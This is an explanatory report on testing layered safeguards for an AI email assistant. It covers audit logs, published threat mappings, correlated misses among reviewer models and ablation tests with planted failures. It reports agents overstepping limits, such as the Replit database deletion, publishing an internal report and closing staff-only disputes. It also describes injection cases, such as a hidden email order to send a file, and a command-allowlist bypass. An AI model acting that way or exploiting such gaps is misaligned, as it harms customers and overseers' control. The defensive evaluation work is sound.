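The log also needs protection from the agent. CyberScoop reports that the joint guidance lists deleted audit trails as a possible consequence of a failure. The Frontier Model Forum considers the software around the model a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. The firm can have that software write the log to storage that the assistant has no tool to change.

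Fuller logs create a new risk because they contain the customers' data. The firm can redact fields, restrict who reads the log and delete old entries, but each of these may leave an investigator without information they later need. Logs are also useful only if they are checked. Kim and colleagues examined six open-source agents and found that all of them recorded their activity but none paired the records with automatic detection of suspicious behaviour.

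### Published mappings

A table in Kim and colleagues' survey matches kinds of defence with seven risks, and it agrees with the mail assistant's table in several places. It lists secure storage of credentials as a defence against data leaks only, and labels that follow data as a defence against leaks and unauthorised actions but not the model's own mistakes.

The survey's entry for output guardrails, which check an agent's answers and tool calls, overstates their coverage. It lists them as covering four risks: obeying the wrong instructions, hallucinations and mistakes, data leaks, and unauthorised actions. But the row groups ten tools, and the table gives no evidence that any one of them covers all four. In tests by Choi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck, one of the ten, let through most attacks that used false data. A buyer who treats the row as a description of each product would overestimate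 most of them.

The survey's case study of AutoGPT, an open-source agent, is a better model for a firm. For each of five known vulnerabilities, Kim and colleagues list which risks the developers' patch reduced and which remained. In one case, an outsider's instructions could make the agent overwrite a configuration file. The patch made the file read-only, which stopped the damage but left the agent as easy to manipulate as before. Another safeguard checked only the first word of a command against a list of permitted commands, so an attacker, or the model by mistake, could add a deletion after a harmless command on the same line.

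*Agentic AI* (2025), from the security organisation OWASP, describes 17 threats and groups the remedies into six playbooks. Each playbook separates prevention, response and detection, much as the coverage table does. OWASP also treats overloading human approvers as a separate threat, which is consistent with the low marks for staff approval above.

One playbook is meant to mitigate three problems: attackers who change an agent's goals, an agent's own misaligned behaviour, and actions that nobody can trace. Its steps include giving the agent fewer tools, checking for changes to its goals, and keeping tamper-proof logs. The logs help with tracing but don't stop the other two problems, and removing tools limits the damage without improving the agent's goals. OWASP also defines misaligned behaviour inconsistently. In one passage it arises without direct malicious input, while in another it includes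 attackers exploiting prompt injection. A firm that follows the second passage could wrongly credit an injection filter with improving its agent's goals.

OWASP also classifies the deletion of Replit's database as an attack on the supply chain, meaning the outside components an agent depends on. The relevant playbook recommends sandboxes, which could have helped. It also recommends signed components, which could not have helped because no attacker had tampered with a component.

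*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) maps defences by the layer of the agent they protect and how long an attack takes to unfold. It leaves seven of its 28 cells empty and describes coverage in the rest as "claimed", a caution the other mappings could adopt. It also recommends several independent controls at different layers. How much two controls achieve together depends heavily on whether they are independent.

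### How much a second layer adds

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If some misses have a shared cause, the figure rises. Let *p* be each check's miss rate and β the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both. Then, approximately,

P(both miss) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the shared cause contributes 0.02 and coincidence contributes 0.08² = 0.0064. Both checks miss about 2.6% of harmful actions, more than two and a half times the 1% expected if they failed independently. A third check with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.1%, because the shared 2% remains however many such checks the firm adds.

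The results of Anthropic's tester study allow the same calculation for a person and an automated reviewer. The reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those, so both together missed 110, or 10.4%. Under independence they would have missed 9.5%:

(116 / 1,053) × (910 / 1,053) ≈ 0.095

People stopped 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those that the reviewer missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. This overlap only partly explains why adding people helped so little. Even if their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have lowered the miss rate only from 11% to 9.5%, because they missed so many commands themselves.

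*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often automated checks miss the same actions, using 560 actions that a check ought to block. Four language models and a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text judged the actions. Two of the models each missed 10.5%, and both missed the same 5.2%. If their misses were independent, that shared figure would have been 1.1%. In the formula above, the difference corresponds to a shared cause behind almost half of each model's misses. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

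Some actions may simply be hard for any model to judge, but Yang could not determine how much of the overlap this explains. The result also does not prove that rules and models fail independently. On another team's set of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules and models missed many of the same ones. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks.

An independent check also adds little if it misses too much. The rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services, which they were not written for. Under a stricter count, extra rules for cloud services reduced the rules' overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But a firm using any three of the models would have gained nothing, because the models already caught every additional action that the new rules caught. A safeguard's own score therefore doesn't show how much it will add to a particular set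 of safeguards.

The stricter count, which treats a referral to a person as a miss, matters for approval steps. One model often referred actions instead of blocking them. It missed 9.8% of bad actions by the stricter count, but 1.4% if referrals counted as catches. A firm should count referrals as catches only to the extent that its staff stop the bad actions referred to them.

### Errors that models share

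Choosing the second reviewer from another company may not prevent shared errors. In Yang's tests, a DeepSeek model shared errors with the American models about as strongly as models from the same company did with each other.

Models' errors also overlap in question answering. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of benchmarks and 42% on another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

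Majority voting doesn't remove such errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a vote among all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues for programming, in which a vote among five models achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if their errors were independent.

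The size of the effect varies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that different companies' models shared confident errors, but on only 46 science questions. The overlap in wrong answers was not statistically significant. Exam questions also differ from an agent's actions, so Yang's figures are more relevant for reviewers.

These results weaken the case for OWASP's advice to require agreement among several agents before critical decisions. Software that compares the contract date with the customer register would be a more independent check for errors than a second model, unless somebody used the same assistant to fill in the register.

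### Planting failures and removing safeguards

A firm can test its table on a copy of the mail assistant with invented customers and an outbox that delivers nothing. It plants one failure of each kind:

- For competence, two test customers called Meyer have similar contracts, and one of them asks for a copy.
- For injection resistance, an email with an ordinary question contains a hidden order to send a file to an outside address.
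- For confidentiality, the firm puts a distinctive phrase in one customer's notes, and another customer writes in a later session.
- For goal alignment, the assistant has a target for closing enquiries and receives a dispute that only staff may settle.

The confidentiality test needs two sessions because a benchmark that clears the agent's memory between tasks can't detect a leak from one task to the next, as Siu and colleagues point out. They also suggest keeping the action the same and varying the task. For example, the firm can have one customer request a complete file and another request only a date. A safeguard that stops the agent from sending the complete file in both cases is blocking legitimate work, since the first customer requested it.

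The firm first runs every test with the safeguards off. If the failure never occurs, the test can't show that a safeguard prevents it. Siu and colleagues note that agents in the WASP benchmark sometimes counted as safe because they weren't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. The firm should therefore record what the assistant tried to do as well as what happened.

It then switches all the safeguards on and removes one at a time. The invented figures below show how many of 40 runs ended in harm.

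| Safeguards on | Wrong Meyer's file sent | Hidden order sends a file | Other customer's note sent | Dispute closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 20 | 15 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All but the file check | 10 | 8 | 0 | 15 |
| All but the incoming filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All but separate memory | 0 | 0 | 19 | 15 |
| All but staff approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The file check and the separate memory clearly work as listed in the table. Removing the filter changes nothing here, but the file check may be stopping the same attacks, so the firm also has to test the filter alone. If hidden orders then succeed in nine runs instead of 18, the filter works but overlaps with the file check. It may still be worth keeping for attacks that send no file, such as an order to delete correspondence, and the firm can plant one of those next.

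None of the four safeguards affects the closed disputes. The difference between 14 and 15 could easily be due to chance, so the firm should change the mark for staff approval under goal alignment to "nothing" for this harm.

Removing a safeguard sometimes improves a result. Kim and colleagues warn that one defence can weaken another, for example when a program that cleans up text removes safety instructions that a later check relies on. Removing safeguards one at a time can expose such conflicts, which testing each safeguard alone would miss.

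The firm should repeat the tests after any change of model, tool or permission, including changes it didn't request. When Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, an older version answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model name in the call records showed the switch. Switching versions can greatly change the results. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. However, Sonnet 4.6 also raised far more false alarms, and some of the difference came from how Yang ran the tests. The firm should therefore log which model answered each call and repeat the tests when the model changes.

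### Signs of a false entry

Some entries deserve suspicion even before the firm has run a test:

- One benchmark score supports several columns. A low attack success rate is evidence about injection resistance, and says nothing about surnames or closed disputes.
- The evidence comes from a category of products, like the survey's output guardrails, and not from the product that the firm uses.
- The seller lists catches but not misses. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to publish an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. They show that the reviewer can catch overeager actions, but not how many it lets through.
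- The entry counts a request for approval as a block. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts which people click through may create an illusion of oversight.
- Two models that read the same record count as two independent layers.
- The test is older than the current model, tools or permissions.
- A safeguard has the same mark in every column, and the only explanation is that it provides "defence in depth". A missing delete tool can earn four identical marks, because it works whatever the cause, but a filter on incoming mail can't.

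Until the firm has better evidence for a suspect cell, it should enter "nothing" there and choose its other safeguards accordingly.
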